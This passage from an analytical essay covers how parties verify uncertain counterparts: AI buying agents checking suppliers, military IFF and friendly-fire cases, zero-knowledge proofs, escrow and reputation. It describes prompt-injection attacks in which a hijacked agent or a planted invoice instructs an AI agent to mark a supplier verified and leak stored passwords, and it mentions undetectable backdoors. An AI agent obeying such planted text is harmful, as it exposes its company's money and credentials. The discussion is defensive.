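A hijacked agent would probably pass both tests. It can summarise a paragraph as well as it could before the hijacking, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and p barely changes. An agent could also forward the probe to a more capable one and sign the answer. The result soon goes out of date too, because an agent that is idle now may be overloaded in a minute.

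The security proof in *AgentDID* also covers these two tests, but it defines readiness by behaviour that outsiders can observe, so it doesn't cover what the agent will do next. The argument about context has a more serious gap because it treats a false hash as a forged signature. A hijacked agent has its own key and doesn't need to forge a signature. It can hash the clean conversation and leave out the instructions it is secretly following.

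Attestation is evidence about which software is running. An area of the processor that even the machine's owner can't alter measures the program loaded into it and signs the result. The buyer compares this measurement with the one it expects. Otsuka and colleagues discuss a proposal that also puts a hash of the model's parameters into the agent's identity record, so changing the model invalidates the identity.

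In the theft at the start of this section, the attacker only gave the agent something to read and left the program and the model unchanged. An attested machine will run a hijacked agent just as reliably as an uncompromised one. Attestation helps against a supplier that swaps in a cheaper model or an intruder who replaces the software, but even then the buyer has to trust the chip's maker and needs some reason to think the expected program is good.

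### Past records and costly signals

A supplier that has delivered 500 orders will probably deliver the next one. But its record doesn't change when an attacker takes over its agent or the firm installs a new model. A dishonest seller can also build a good record by filling 50 orders of $20 each at a small profit, then disappear with the first $1,000 payment. The buyer should therefore give most weight to past orders of similar size. Reviews from other agents are even easier to fake, because one operator can run hundreds of copies of an agent that praise each other.

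A costly signal is something the counterpart does that an impostor would not find worth doing. It is reliable evidence if a genuine supplier gains more from being believed than it spends on the signal, and an impostor would gain less than it would spend.

Suppose the supplier leaves a $1,500 deposit with a third party, which pays it to the buyer if the parts don't arrive. A genuine supplier gets the deposit back after a month, so at 4% annual interest it loses about $5. An impostor hopes to steal $1,000. If it would forfeit the deposit 80% of the time, the deposit costs it $1,200 on average and the fraud loses money. If disputes are so slow or uncertain that it would forfeit the deposit only 60% of the time, the average cost drops to $900 and the fraud is profitable.

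The honest supplier wastes almost nothing here. *The Co-evolution of Costly Signaling and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Abolhasani, Moghimi-Araghi and Salahshour, 2026) reviews theoretical work which found that honesty depends on the cost of cheating or on underlying trade-offs, not just on how much honest senders waste. An expensive website or a paid advertisement is therefore poor evidence by itself, because an impostor can buy one at the same price.

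In their own simulations, 1,800 simulated players chose among 100 signals, each costing the same for every player, and decided whether to cooperate based on the signal their opponent sent. In the prisoner's dilemma, where cheating a cooperator gives the highest payoff, signals that won cooperation spread, attracted exploiters and then lost their effect. Some cooperation survived, but in most encounters one player cooperated and the other took advantage. In a game where mutual cooperation gave a higher payoff than cheating, nearly everyone cooperated and the players settled on low-cost signals. Even a low-cost signal can help when interests agree, but a payment to a stranger is closer to the prisoner's dilemma.

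A deposit also does little to stop a hijacker, because the supplier loses the money, not the hijacker. But it compensates the buyer and gives the supplier a reason to guard its agent better.

### Programs that read each other

In theory, an agent could verify a counterpart's intent by reading its source code. In *Program Equilibrium* (2004), Moshe Tennenholtz worked out what this would achieve.

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. With the payoffs Abolhasani and colleagues use, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Defecting is better whatever the other player does, so in a single round two self-interested players both defect and get 1 each.

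Tennenholtz had each player submit a program that receives the other program's text and then picks a move. Suppose both players submit a program that cooperates if the other text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Both then get 3. A player who submits anything else faces defection and gets at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch. This allows strangers to cooperate in a single round, without reputation or later punishment. More generally, Tennenholtz proved that programs can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each player at least as much as that player could secure alone.

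The program is fragile, since one extra blank line in the other program's text makes it defect. Caspar Oesterheld's *Robust Program Equilibrium* (2019) describes a more robust one. With a small probability, say 5%, it cooperates. Otherwise it simulates the other program playing against it and copies its move. Two such programs cooperate even if different people wrote them. Each simulation can start another, but the 5% chance ends the chain after 20 runs on average. A program that always defects gets 5 one time in 20 and otherwise 1, an average of 1.2, which is less than it would get by cooperating.

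Large neural networks don't fit this scheme well. Their behaviour comes from billions of numbers, and nobody can find a rule such as "cooperate if the other side does" by reading them. It is easy to check whether two models are identical, but an agent's behaviour also depends on its instructions and on everything it has read. A buyer's agent and a seller's agent that run the same model have different goals, so they aren't the same program in Tennenholtz's sense.

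For the buyer to simulate the supplier's agent, the supplier would have to hand over the agent's model and private instructions, including the lowest price it will accept. The agent might notice that it was in a simulation and behave better than usual. Testing could also miss a hidden trigger. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim et al., 2022) shows that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a classifier can plant a trigger that no efficient test of its behaviour will find. The buyer would also need attestation to know that the code it read is the code the supplier is running.

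The idea works better for small programs. The two firms could use a short escrow program that holds the payment until the carrier confirms delivery. Both sides can read a hundred lines of code, and once the money is in escrow, neither needs to predict what the other's language model will do with it.

### What a buyer can prove about a supplier's agent

Even the strongest evidence depends on an assumption that the buyer has to accept.

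| Claim | Evidence | How far the buyer can rely on it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent holds the supplier's key | Challenge and response | Provable, unless someone has stolen the key |
| The supplier lets the agent do this | Signed delegation | Provable, if the chain starts with a key the buyer trusts |
| The agent runs a particular program | Attestation | Provable, if the chip is sound |
| The agent works properly | Test task | Likely, for a short time |
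| The supplier intends to deliver | Similar past orders, a deposit | Likely, while cheating costs more than it earns |
| Nobody has hijacked the agent | Ordinary requests, no surprises | Slightly more likely at best |
| The agent will keep its word after payment | None that settles it | Impossible to check in advance |

The hijacked agent from the start of this section would have passed the tests for its key, its program and its working order, and the supplier's good record would have counted in its favour. The signed delegation is the only evidence here that would reliably have stopped the payment, and only if the supplier had written it so that it did not cover bank details.

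## Checking when the check itself is dangerous

The buying agent's checks have so far taken money, time and a little goodwill. But some checks also give a hostile counterpart a chance to attack. A guard who walks up to a car to ask for papers comes within the driver's reach. A buying agent that opens a document to verify a supplier may read instructions that an impostor has hidden in it.

We have to count c, the cost of the check, separately from the danger that the counterpart attacks when checked. The verifier incurs c whoever the counterpart is, but only a hostile counterpart attacks. Danger from anyone else belongs in c because it is present even when the counterpart is friendly. For example, if the sentry calls out to a friend, an enemy hiding in the bushes can still hear him.

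### Adding danger to the calculation

Let h be the chance that a hostile counterpart harms the verifier during the check, and H the size of that harm. Going ahead unchecked loses pL on average. Checking loses c, plus p(1 − d)L from impostors that the check misses, plus p·h·H from attacks during the check. If the check never rejects a genuine counterpart, it beats going ahead when

p·(d·L − h·H) > c

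Suppose the buying agent's $2 check catches 90% of impostors but requires the agent to open a document. One impostor in ten plants instructions in the document that make the agent leak passwords, which costs the company $5,000. Then d·L is $900 and h·H is $500, so checking is better than paying unchecked when p is above 0.5%. If the document were safe, the threshold would be 0.22%.

The agent can also decline, and danger makes declining more attractive too. With a genuine order worth $20, the range of p in which the agent should check shrinks from both ends:

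| Expected harm from each impostor checked (h·H) | Check when p is between |
|---|---|
| $0 | 0.22% and 15% |
| $500 | 0.5% and 2.9% |
| $700 | 1.0% and 2.2% |
| $798 or more | never |

Once h·H reaches d·L, here $900, checking can't beat paying unchecked, even if the check is free. The check stops being useful earlier, at $798, because from there either paying unchecked or declining beats it at any value of p. The agent should then decline if p is above about 2% and pay unchecked otherwise.

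### When the alternative is to open fire

For a soldier, the alternative to checking may be to shoot. Let r be the chance that a stranger is hostile, q the chance that a hostile stranger strikes during the check, N the harm of that strike, and M the harm of firing on a friend. Firing at once costs (1 − r)·M on average, and identifying first costs r·q·N. The soldier should therefore identify first when

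r·q·N < (1 − r)·M

which is the same as r being below M/(M + q·N). If the two harms are equal and q is 0.2, the threshold is 5/6. A soldier who thinks a stranger is 80% likely to be an enemy should still find out before he fires. If a hostile stranger is certain to strike during the check, the threshold drops to 1/2.

It is easy to forget q. The earlier estimate for the USS Vincennes left it out by assuming that waiting would certainly let an attacker kill 37 sailors, which put the captain's threshold for firing at 89%. If an attacker had only a one-in-five chance of hitting the ship during another check, the threshold would have been 97.5%.

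The formula assumes that identification is always right and that firing always stops an attacker. If the soldier may miss, firing first protects him less, so he should be more willing to check. If the check may mislead him, it is less useful. He may also be able to take cover or leave, which is often the best choice but is not in the formula.

### Fear of being struck first

A friend can also shoot the soldier during the check. When two patrols from the same army meet in the dark, each may fire because it expects the other to. Let s be the chance that a friendly stranger fires by mistake while the soldier is checking. If N and M are equal, he should identify first when r is below (1 − s)/(1 − s + q). With q at 0.2, the threshold is 83% when friends never fire by mistake, 71% when half of them do, and 33% when nine in ten do.

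Every soldier who shortens his check raises s for everyone he meets. Thomas Schelling described the same problem in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), using the example of an armed householder who comes downstairs and finds an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to.

Bai's model of two competing firms, which extends Wald's problem of when to stop gathering evidence, shows how such fear reduces how much they learn. Fairly optimistic firms may gather no information at all. A fairly pessimistic firm gathers it for a while and becomes more hopeful as no bad news arrives. It then stops at a random moment and takes the risky step, because its rival could move just before a predictable stopping time.

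Caution can also spread from one firm to another in this model, because in the early stages a firm is willing to gather more information when it expects its rival to gather more.

Bai's firms also can't see each other act, which strengthens their motive to move first. Bai contrasts this with a model by Bobtcheff and colleagues in which a firm can see its rival take the risky step. There, a firm about to move first suspects that its rival has found bad news and quit, so it gathers more information before it acts. Armed parties might likewise gain time to check by visibly showing restraint, for instance by halting in the open with weapons lowered.

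The comparison with soldiers is loose. Bai's firms are unsure about a market, not about each other, and in the main version of the model a firm that comes second in a good market still makes a profit. A soldier who lets the other side fire first may be killed, so he is probably under more pressure to act first.

### How aircraft ask each other who they are

Military aircraft often have to identify each other from miles away. They use identification friend or foe (IFF), a system in which an interrogator sends a coded radio signal and a transponder on the other aircraft replies in code. Modern military sets encrypt the exchange with secret keys that crews change regularly, so this is a challenge and response like the buying agent's exchange with a nonce.

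A valid reply is strong evidence of a friend, but silence is much weaker evidence of an enemy, because a friend with battle damage, an outdated key or a transponder switched off is silent too. Suppose one unknown aircraft in 50 is hostile, hostile aircraft never reply, and 95% of friends do. Silence then raises the chance of an enemy from 2% to 29%, far below the 5/6 threshold.

Both sides also reveal themselves by transmitting. A radar echo has to travel out and back, so it weakens with the fourth power of the distance, while a one-way signal weakens only with the square. An enemy who only listens can therefore often detect a transmitter from much farther away than radar of similar power could. The transponder is exposed to more listeners than the interrogator because it replies in nearly all directions, while the interrogator's beam reaches mainly those in its path. An enemy with receivers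 in several places can compare the signals to locate the aircraft.

An enemy who could imitate the question could make a transponder reply on demand. Encrypting the question prevents this, because the transponder replies only to questions with the right code. If the code includes the time, a recorded question soon stops working. But the enemy can still hear replies to genuine questions, so crews near the front have a reason to switch their transponders off, even though this puts them in more danger from their own side.

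### The USS Gettysburg and three F-15Es

In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18 over the Red Sea from the carrier it was escorting, the USS Harry S. Truman. Both crew members ejected and survived. Seck (2025) reported in *Five minutes of chaos* that the Navy's investigation found that a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment had contributed to the shootdown. In the Vincennes case, by contrast, investigators concluded that the equipment had worked and the crew had misread it.

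Counting lives gives a warship little reason to hold fire when the jet carries only two people. If an attack would kill 37 sailors and q is 0.2, the threshold for firing is only 21%. The pilots are protected because r is very low for aircraft near their own carrier, but the ship has to know where those aircraft are, which takes trained people and working equipment.

The loss of three American F-15E fighters over Kuwait in March 2026 is harder to explain. CENTCOM, the US command for the Middle East, reported in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) that Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot the jets down shortly after 7 a.m. local time, during attacks by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones. It said that all six crew members ejected safely, Kuwait had acknowledged the incident, and the cause was under investigation. Seven months later, the Congressional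 Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026) still cited only CENTCOM's report for these losses.

Unnamed sources told The Wall Street Journal that a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 pilot fired three missiles, according to The Daily Beast's *Trump Humiliated by Allied Pilot Who Downed $100 Million Worth of U.S. Jets* (2026). An Iranian drone had recently killed six American soldiers at a Kuwaiti port, and Kuwaiti forces were on edge.

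Three Iranian pilots offered another explanation on Iranian state television, where they said they had flown two F-5 jets into the area and caused the confusion (Binnie, 2026, *Iran conflict 2026*). They may be right, but they and their government have an obvious reason to claim the credit.

It is still unclear whether the Kuwaiti pilot checked at all. Both the F/A-18 and the F-15E carry IFF equipment, and The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) treats the failure to identify the F-15Es as the most important unexplained point. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*, a former US Air Force pilot said that a pilot on air defence normally interrogates the other aircraft first and, if no friendly reply comes, goes to look at it.

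Hindustan Times' *Kuwait shoots down US jets* also quotes the same man as saying that a silent transponder would not have justified firing without some sign of hostile intent. He is right about a pilot under "weapons tight" but not about one under "weapons free", so whether a silent transponder justified firing depends on what Kuwait had ordered that morning.

TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18's Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day* reports another pilot's view that someone might launch one missile by accident, but not three. A mistaken identification is easier to repeat. If the fault lay in the Kuwaiti jet's own interrogator, or in a code that all three F-15Es shared, none of them would have appeared to reply. The Kuwaiti pilot could then have treated the three missing replies as independent evidence, even though they had the same cause.

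A visual check can still misidentify an aircraft. According to TWZ, two American F-15s shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over Iraq in 1994 after a visual check, killing 26 people. A visual check also brings the pilot close to an aircraft that may be hostile, which raises q.

### Who should carry the risk

To apply the formula to the use of force, somebody has to decide how to weigh a soldier's death against a bystander's. The law requires attackers to do what is feasible to verify a target, but it doesn't settle that question.

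In *Military Ethics of Fighting Terror* (2005), the philosopher Asa Kasher and the Israeli general Amos Yadlin ranked the safety of a state's own soldiers above that of foreign bystanders in territory the state doesn't effectively control. They argued that a soldier is a citizen in uniform, often a conscript, and that his state needs a compelling reason to endanger him. They didn't think sparing bystanders was reason enough when terrorists operated among them outside the state's control.

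The philosophers Michael Walzer and Avishai Margalit replied in *Israel: Civilians & Combatants* (2009) that the distinction that matters in war is between combatants and non-combatants, whatever their nationality. They imagined that Hezbollah had seized an Israeli kibbutz, with Israelis inside in one version and villagers from southern Lebanon in another. Walzer and Margalit held that the Israeli army should take equal care in every version, which means that its soldiers should accept equal risk.

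We can express the disagreement as how much a bystander's life counts relative to a soldier's. Suppose one life is at stake on each side and q is 0.2. If the two lives count equally, the soldier should identify first until r reaches 83%. If the bystander's life counts half as much, the threshold is 71%, and if it counts a tenth as much, the threshold is 33%. Kasher and Yadlin ranked the lives but didn't say how much more one counts than the other, so their view is compatible with many thresholds, and some of them would allow soldiers to fire on people who are probably harmless.

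Kasher and Yadlin have a point that the state owes something special to conscripts, who didn't choose to be there. But a special duty doesn't usually entitle the state to shift a conscript's danger onto a stranger. The state can meet much of that duty with better armour, more training or a safer way to check. Walzer and Margalit's test is also easier to use, since a commander can ask how long he would wait if his own citizens were in the house. Their test doesn't settle how much risk he should accept even then.

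To avoid the dilemma, the roboticist Ronald Arkin suggested using robots. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), he argued that an armed robot can hold its fire when it is unsure of a target because it doesn't need to protect itself. In the formula, N then shrinks to the price of a machine, so the threshold for firing rises to nearly 100%. Arkin also hoped that robots would avoid the mistake of the Vincennes crew, who made new evidence fit what they already believed.

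That works only if the robot isn't protecting anyone. A missile battery that protects a ship or a town has to include the people there in N. Armies may also be unwilling to lose expensive machines, and whoever writes the software can set N as high as the army likes.

For waiting to help, the machine must also be able to get new information. Devitt (2021), in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, considers a drone that normally combines information from its camera, a human operator and outside intelligence. If an enemy cuts its communications, the camera alone may not justify an attack, and the drone may have to withdraw. Devitt also cites critics who argue that autonomous weapons can't follow the reasoning about necessity, discrimination and proportionality that the law requires, a limitation that more time would not fix.

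Devitt retells a story from Paul Scharre, a former American soldier. A little girl herding goats in Afghanistan circled his sniper team and reported its position to the Taliban by radio. The soldiers didn't consider shooting her, though Scharre thought a machine might lawfully have done so. Further observation would only have increased the machine's confidence that she was helping the enemy.

Enemies would also learn to exploit a machine that always waits. Devitt notes that a fighter can use being mistaken for a civilian to attack, and can encourage the mistake by hiding his weapons or travelling with a child. Arkin's argument is strongest for a robot that works alone, can retreat and is cheap enough to lose. Even unarmed, such a robot could help by approaching an unknown car at a checkpoint while the soldiers stayed behind a wall.

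### Checking from a safer position

A verifier can often make a check safer by accepting a less accurate one. The buying agent's document check saves the company $400 per impostor, because it prevents $900 of loss but causes $500 of harm. Suppose the agent could instead compare the message with public records, which no impostor can tamper with, and catch only 60% of impostors. This weaker check would save $600 per impostor, $200 more than the document check.

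In **passive observation**, the verifier watches or listens without sending anything. A sentry can quietly watch how a group moves. Network software can detect hostile scanners from their failed connections, as Jung and colleagues' method does. The counterpart doesn't learn that anyone is watching, so it has less reason to strike. But the verifier can use only what the counterpart happens to reveal, and a careful impostor will imitate a friend.

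An enemy can also tamper with what the verifier sees. Devitt describes a soldier in a tank who is aiming at a lawful target when her data feed shows civilians in front of it. The enemy has faked the feed, but by coincidence civilians really are there. She is right to hold her fire, but only by luck. The feed would have shown civilians whether or not any were there, so its likelihood ratio was 1 and it gave her no evidence of their presence.

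**Distance.** A barrier 100 metres down the road gives soldiers more time to judge a driver and puts them farther from a bomb, so it lowers both h and H. Sending a robot to look has the same effect. The software equivalent is to open a suspicious file on an isolated machine that holds no passwords. Distance usually makes the check less accurate, though a robot's camera may show more than a frightened man could see with a torch.

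**A third party can do the checking.** An air controller who tracks every friendly flight can tell two pilots that they are on the same side, so neither has to approach the other to find out. Likewise, a bank can confirm who owns an account, so a buying agent doesn't have to open anything the supplier sent. This moves the danger to the third party, which helps if the third party is better protected or already has the answer. But when a controller makes a mistake, everyone who relies on him makes it too, and an enemy gains more by deceiving or capturing him than by doing the same to one pilot.

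### Proofs that reveal only membership

A guard who calls out his challenge word gives it away. The secret handshake, a cryptographic protocol that Balfanz and colleagues introduced in 2003, avoids this problem. It lets two members of a group recognise each other, but an outsider who tries the same exchange doesn't even learn whether the other party is a member.

The group's administrator keeps a master secret, t. Each member receives a pseudonym and a personal secret that the administrator computes from t and the pseudonym. When two strangers meet:

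1. They exchange pseudonyms and random numbers. Software turns the pseudonyms into two points on a mathematical curve, A and B.
2. The first member's personal secret is t·A, and the second's is t·B. Each combines their own secret with the other's point, using a function e called a pairing. Both get the same result, because e(t·A, B) = e(A, t·B).
3. Each sends a hash of this result and the random numbers, and compares the hash it receives with the one it expects.

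An outsider has no valid personal secret, so it can't compute the shared result, and the hash it receives looks random. Members should use each pseudonym only once, because an eavesdropper could recognise a reused one. The handshake doesn't protect members if an enemy captures a member's device, and it can't expose a traitor.

Zero-knowledge proofs are more flexible. They let one party prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else. One of the simplest, by Claus Schnorr, proves that someone knows the secret number used to compute a public key. In a toy version that keeps only the remainder after dividing by 23, the secret is 3 and the public key is 2³ = 8.

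1. The prover picks a random number, say 5, and sends 2⁵ = 32, which leaves 9.
2. The verifier replies with a random challenge, say 4.
3. The prover computes 5 + 4 × 3 = 17. Powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps here, so it sends 17 − 11 = 6.
4. The verifier computes 2⁶ = 64, which leaves 18. It also computes 9 × 8⁴, which leaves 18 too, so it accepts.

A prover who didn't know the secret could pass only by guessing the challenge in advance, which is practically impossible in real systems because they use numbers hundreds of digits long. The verifier learns nothing about the secret as long as it picks its challenges at random, because anyone could write an equally good record of the exchange by choosing the challenge and the final answer first, then working out an opening message to fit. This also means the verifier can't use its record to convince anybody else.

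An extension lets the prover show that it knows the secret behind one of the keys on a list, without revealing which one. A supplier's agent could prove that it belongs to one of 200 approved firms before it gives its name. But whoever asks for the proof learns that the agent is on the list, so if being on the list is dangerous, the agent needs the secret handshake instead.

Neither method hides that somebody has transmitted. A pilot who answers with a perfect zero-knowledge proof still sends a radio signal, which an enemy can trace back to him.

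### When the evidence can attack the reader

AI agents face a danger that soldiers don't, because a language model reads evidence and instructions as the same kind of text. A counterpart can therefore hide commands in the document that is supposed to prove its identity. The manipulated Agent Card, which contained instructions for other agents to recommend its owner, was a mild case. In a worse case, an invoice could contain instructions to mark the supplier as verified and send it the buying agent's stored passwords.

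The company can lower h by letting the model read as little as possible. Ordinary code can first check the signature, the nonce and the bank account, and reject any message that fails before the model sees it. This code only compares numbers, so it doesn't follow instructions written in the message. These checks won't stop planted text that a hijacked supplier's agent passes on under a valid signature.

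The company can lower H by giving the reading to a second model that has no passwords, can't make payments and may return only answers from a fixed list. An attacker who takes over this model with planted instructions can steal little, but can still make it answer that the supplier is genuine, so the check will catch fewer impostors. Suppose using the second model removes the whole $5,000 harm but lowers the share of impostors caught from 90% to 70%. The check then saves $700 per impostor instead of $400.

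The second model's answer alone should never be enough to release a payment. An impostor that has learned which wording fools the model can send the same wording to every company that uses that model.

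## Dealing with a counterpart who stays unverified

Sometimes the buying agent can't find out who sent a message because nobody answers the supplier's phone, a good check costs more than the order is worth, or the evidence conflicts. The agent can still reduce L, the amount it stands to lose.

A spending cap is the simplest way to do this. Suppose the company lets the agent pay an unverified supplier only $100 in advance and the rest of the $1,000 after delivery. L then falls from $1,000 to $100, as it does when the company can recover most of a payment. The value of p below which a $2 check is not worthwhile (c/L) rises from 0.2% to 2%. If no check is available, the value of p above which the agent should decline also rises, from 2% to 17%.

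This works because the company still gets the whole order and its $20 gain. If the supplier refuses these terms and the agent orders a tenth as much, L falls, but G also falls, to $2, so the limit is back at 2%. Ordering less from a suspicious stranger puts less money at risk without making the order a better bet.

An impostor can get round a cap by sending ten invoices for $100, or one invoice under each of ten names. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), a study for the UK payments regulator, found some evidence that fraudsters do something similar by getting victims to make several small payments instead of one large one. (In an APP, or authorised push payment, scam, the victim is tricked into sending the money.) The company should therefore cap the total it has at risk with all unverified suppliers together, although impostors may then use up that total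 and leave no room for honest newcomers.

### Delay, escrow, isolation and referral

A holding period delays the last irreversible step so that somebody has time to notice a fraud. Once the money has gone, banks usually can't recover it. British banks recovered only 16% of the money in the APP claims they had to reimburse, according to Frontier Economics.

Waiting helps only if someone uses the time to check. UK Finance, the banks' trade association, says victims of romance scams can make around ten payments before they realise what is happening (LBC, *APP fraud losses have fallen by an estimated £73m per year*). When a message names a new bank account, the agent could hold the payment for two days and write to the supplier at its old address. If genuine suppliers object in time to 70% of frauds, the average loss falls to $300, and a further $2 check is worthwhile only when p is above 0.67%.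 However, honest suppliers are paid later, and impostors will insist that they can't wait. If the company can also recall a payment after sending it, a dishonest buyer can take the parts and then recall the money.

In escrow, a third party holds the money until the parts arrive. An impostor who never ships gets nothing, but the buyer pays the fee on every order. A $10 fee is worth paying only when p is above 1%, and a $20 fee uses up the whole gain from a genuine order. Impostors can ship a box of bricks to trigger the payment, or recommend an escrow company that they run themselves. The buyer therefore has to verify the escrow company, but can do this once and then use the same company for every supplier.

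Isolation protects the agent when it opens a suspicious file, and it can do the same for software from a new supplier, such as a delivery-tracking program. The software is less useful on an isolated machine because it can't access the company's real orders. It may also cause no harm until somebody moves it to the main network, so a week without problems in isolation is weak evidence that it is safe.

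The agent can also refer the payment to an employee. British banks have specialist teams who talk to customers about risky payments, a practice staff described to Frontier Economics as "breaking the spell". If ten minutes of an employee's time costs $15, even a perfect referral is worthwhile only when p is between 1.5% and 25%. One person can handle 48 cases in an eight-hour day, so an impostor who sends 500 odd-looking messages can hide the one that matters, or tire the employee into approving everything.

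### Moving the loss to whoever can check cheaply

The buyer may not be the best party to do the checking. The bank that opened an impostor's account has already seen somebody's identity documents and can watch money move through the account. If the bank can spot a suspicious account for ten cents, while the buying agent's check costs $2, then moving a $1,000 loss from the buyer to the bank lowers the threshold for checking from 0.2% to 0.01%. Lawyers call the party that can prevent a loss most cheaply the cheapest cost avoider.

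Unlike a cap, moving the loss to another party reduces what an impostor can steal only if that party acts to prevent fraud, and it may do so simply by turning away every customer it finds hard to judge. A buyer who expects a refund also has less reason to be careful, and may report a genuine purchase as fraud.

### Starting small

The company can raise a new supplier's $100 cap each time the supplier delivers, so that the amount at risk grows with the company's trust.

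The economist Joel Watson modelled such relationships in *Starting Small and Commitment*. Two partners, each unsure whether the other is trustworthy, set the stakes together and decide separately whether to cooperate or betray the other. In the most efficient equilibria, the stakes generally start small and grow, and the partners soon reveal whether they are good or bad. Two good partners can cooperate no matter how pessimistic they are at first.

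Low stakes help because they tempt bad partners to cheat early, as argued in a research grant summary on Grantome. Its examples are treaties on arms reductions and troop withdrawals, since countries rarely make a huge agreement quickly.

The stakes must not grow too fast, or an impostor will do better by waiting to cheat. Suppose an impostor loses 10% of an order's value whenever it fills the order honestly, because it has to buy the parts from somebody else, and that each order carries a 20% chance that the buyer then discovers the impostor or stops buying. The table compares orders that grow by 25% with orders that double.

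| Order the impostor steals | Size, growing by 25% | Impostor's average gain | Size, doubling | Impostor's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | $100 | $100 | $100 | $100 |
| 2nd | $125 | $90 | $200 | $150 |
| 3rd | $156 | $80 | $400 | $230 |
| 4th | $195 | $70 | $800 | $358 |
| 5th | $244 | $60 | $1,600 | $563 |

If each order is 25% larger than the last, the impostor does best by stealing the first $100, but if orders double, it gains by waiting. The dividing line in this example is growth of 37.5% per order. In *Starting Small*, an experiment built around a similar limit, Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson had subjects play a prisoner's dilemma twice and let some of them choose how to divide the stakes between the rounds. To encourage cooperation, the second round should have larger stakes than the first, "but not too much larger".

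If a supplier steals an early order, the buyer learns a lot at a cost of $100. If 10% of new suppliers are impostors and 90% of impostors steal the first order, a supplier that delivers it has only a 1.1% chance of being an impostor.

The remaining impostors gain by waiting. If an impostor breaks even on honest orders and runs no risk of losing the buyer, waiting benefits it however slowly the cap on order size grows. Even if the cap grows by 25% with each order, the impostor can fill eleven orders and steal the twelfth, worth $1,164. More small orders won't expose it, because it behaves exactly like a genuine supplier until it steals. The company can stop raising the cap at an amount it can afford to lose, then pay for one thorough check before going higher.

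### Why cheap names are bad for newcomers

Starting small also fails if a thief who steals $100 can come back the next day under a new name. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) worked out how this affects a whole community.

In their model, players meet at random each round and play a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. A lone defector gets 2 and the victim loses 1. Everyone can look up what each name has done before, and after every round some players leave and new ones replace them.

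If nobody can change names, players can welcome newcomers and punish anyone who cheated in the previous round. Players then have no incentive to cheat, and the only defections are mistakes and the punishments for them. But if players can change names freely, a cheater can take a new one and be welcomed again. Threatening to stop cooperating with everybody after any defection would deter cheating in theory, but in practice one malicious player or one typing mistake would end cooperation permanently.

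In Friedman and Resnick's solution, newcomers "pay their dues" by cooperating with established players, who sometimes defect against them. If a tenth of the players leave each round, established players must defect in about 58% of their meetings with newcomers to deter players from starting over under a new identity. This lowers the average payoff from 1 to about 0.95.

No equilibrium does much better than this when the population is large and players occasionally make mistakes. An established name has to be worth enough more than a new one to keep cheats from changing names. Dues create that difference with less total loss because the established player gains part of what the newcomer loses. A slow start keeps trades small, which leaves both sides worse off, so Friedman and Resnick rank it below dues. By their reasoning, a new supplier that ships a full order before payment, or gives a discount,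 may serve the buyer better than one that starts with tiny orders.

They found dues of this kind online. An eBay seller might wait for a new buyer's cheque to clear but ship to an established buyer immediately. Among people who traded cards for the game Magic, a trader without a reputation had to send cards first and trust the other to send theirs. Honest newcomers put up with this treatment because nobody can distinguish them from cheats who have returned under new names.

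### Paying or proving your way in

A community can charge for each new name instead. Established players can then treat newcomers well from the start, because a cheat would have to pay again to return under a new name. The fee itself isn't wasted, because someone else receives it.

But a fee high enough to deter rich cheats may shut out honest people who are poorer. In Friedman and Resnick's example, poor players value money 100 times as much as wealthy ones. A lifetime of cooperation is worth about 10 to each player, and one act of cheating gains 1. Only a fee above 100 would deter a wealthy player, but no poor player would pay more than 10. A fee is also a greater burden on a supplier that expects two orders than on one that expects 200. A refundable deposit is easier on honest newcomers who can raise the money, but somebody has to decide when a player forfeits it.

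A community can avoid the fee by having an intermediary confirm each person's identity and certify only one pseudonym per person in that community. Friedman and Resnick call these pseudonyms "once-in-a-lifetime" identifiers and show that they restore nearly full cooperation, because a cheat can't return under a new one.

A blind signature lets the intermediary certify a pseudonym without learning whose it is. Friedman and Resnick compare it to signing an envelope lined with carbon paper. The player writes a chosen pseudonym on a slip of paper and seals it inside. The intermediary checks the player's identity and signs the outside, and the carbon copies the signature onto the slip, which the intermediary never reads. The player should wait a while before using the pseudonym, or the intermediary could guess whose it is from the timing.

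This shuts out people who can't prove their identity to the intermediary, perhaps because they have no papers. It is also harder to apply to suppliers, since one person can register several companies. The intermediary would have to find out who owns each one, which brings back much of the burden of checking.

### Matching the name before a bank transfer

Banks have to deal with unverified payees on a large scale. According to the European Payments Council's *2025* (2026), its Verification of Payee scheme started on 5 October 2025, and more than 2,700 banks and other payment firms joined within six months.

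The payer enters a name and an account number, and the payer's bank asks the payee's bank whether they match. The Euro Banking Association's *Key Challenges for VOP Matching Checks* (2025) lists four possible answers: match, close match, no match and verification not possible. A close match comes with the account holder's real name. If the answer is anything other than a match, the payer's bank warns that the money may go to someone else, but the payer can still send it. Swan, a payment firm that offers the check, says the answer takes under five seconds.

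Natixis CIB's *Verification of Payee* gives one bank's results for December and January. The last column suggests how a buying agent might respond.

| Answer | Share of checks | What the agent could do |
|---|---|---|
| Match | 66% | Pay within its normal limits |
| Close match | 13% | Compare the returned name with the contract |
| No match | 19% | Hold the payment and call a number already on file |
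| No answer | 2% | Apply the low cap for unverified suppliers |

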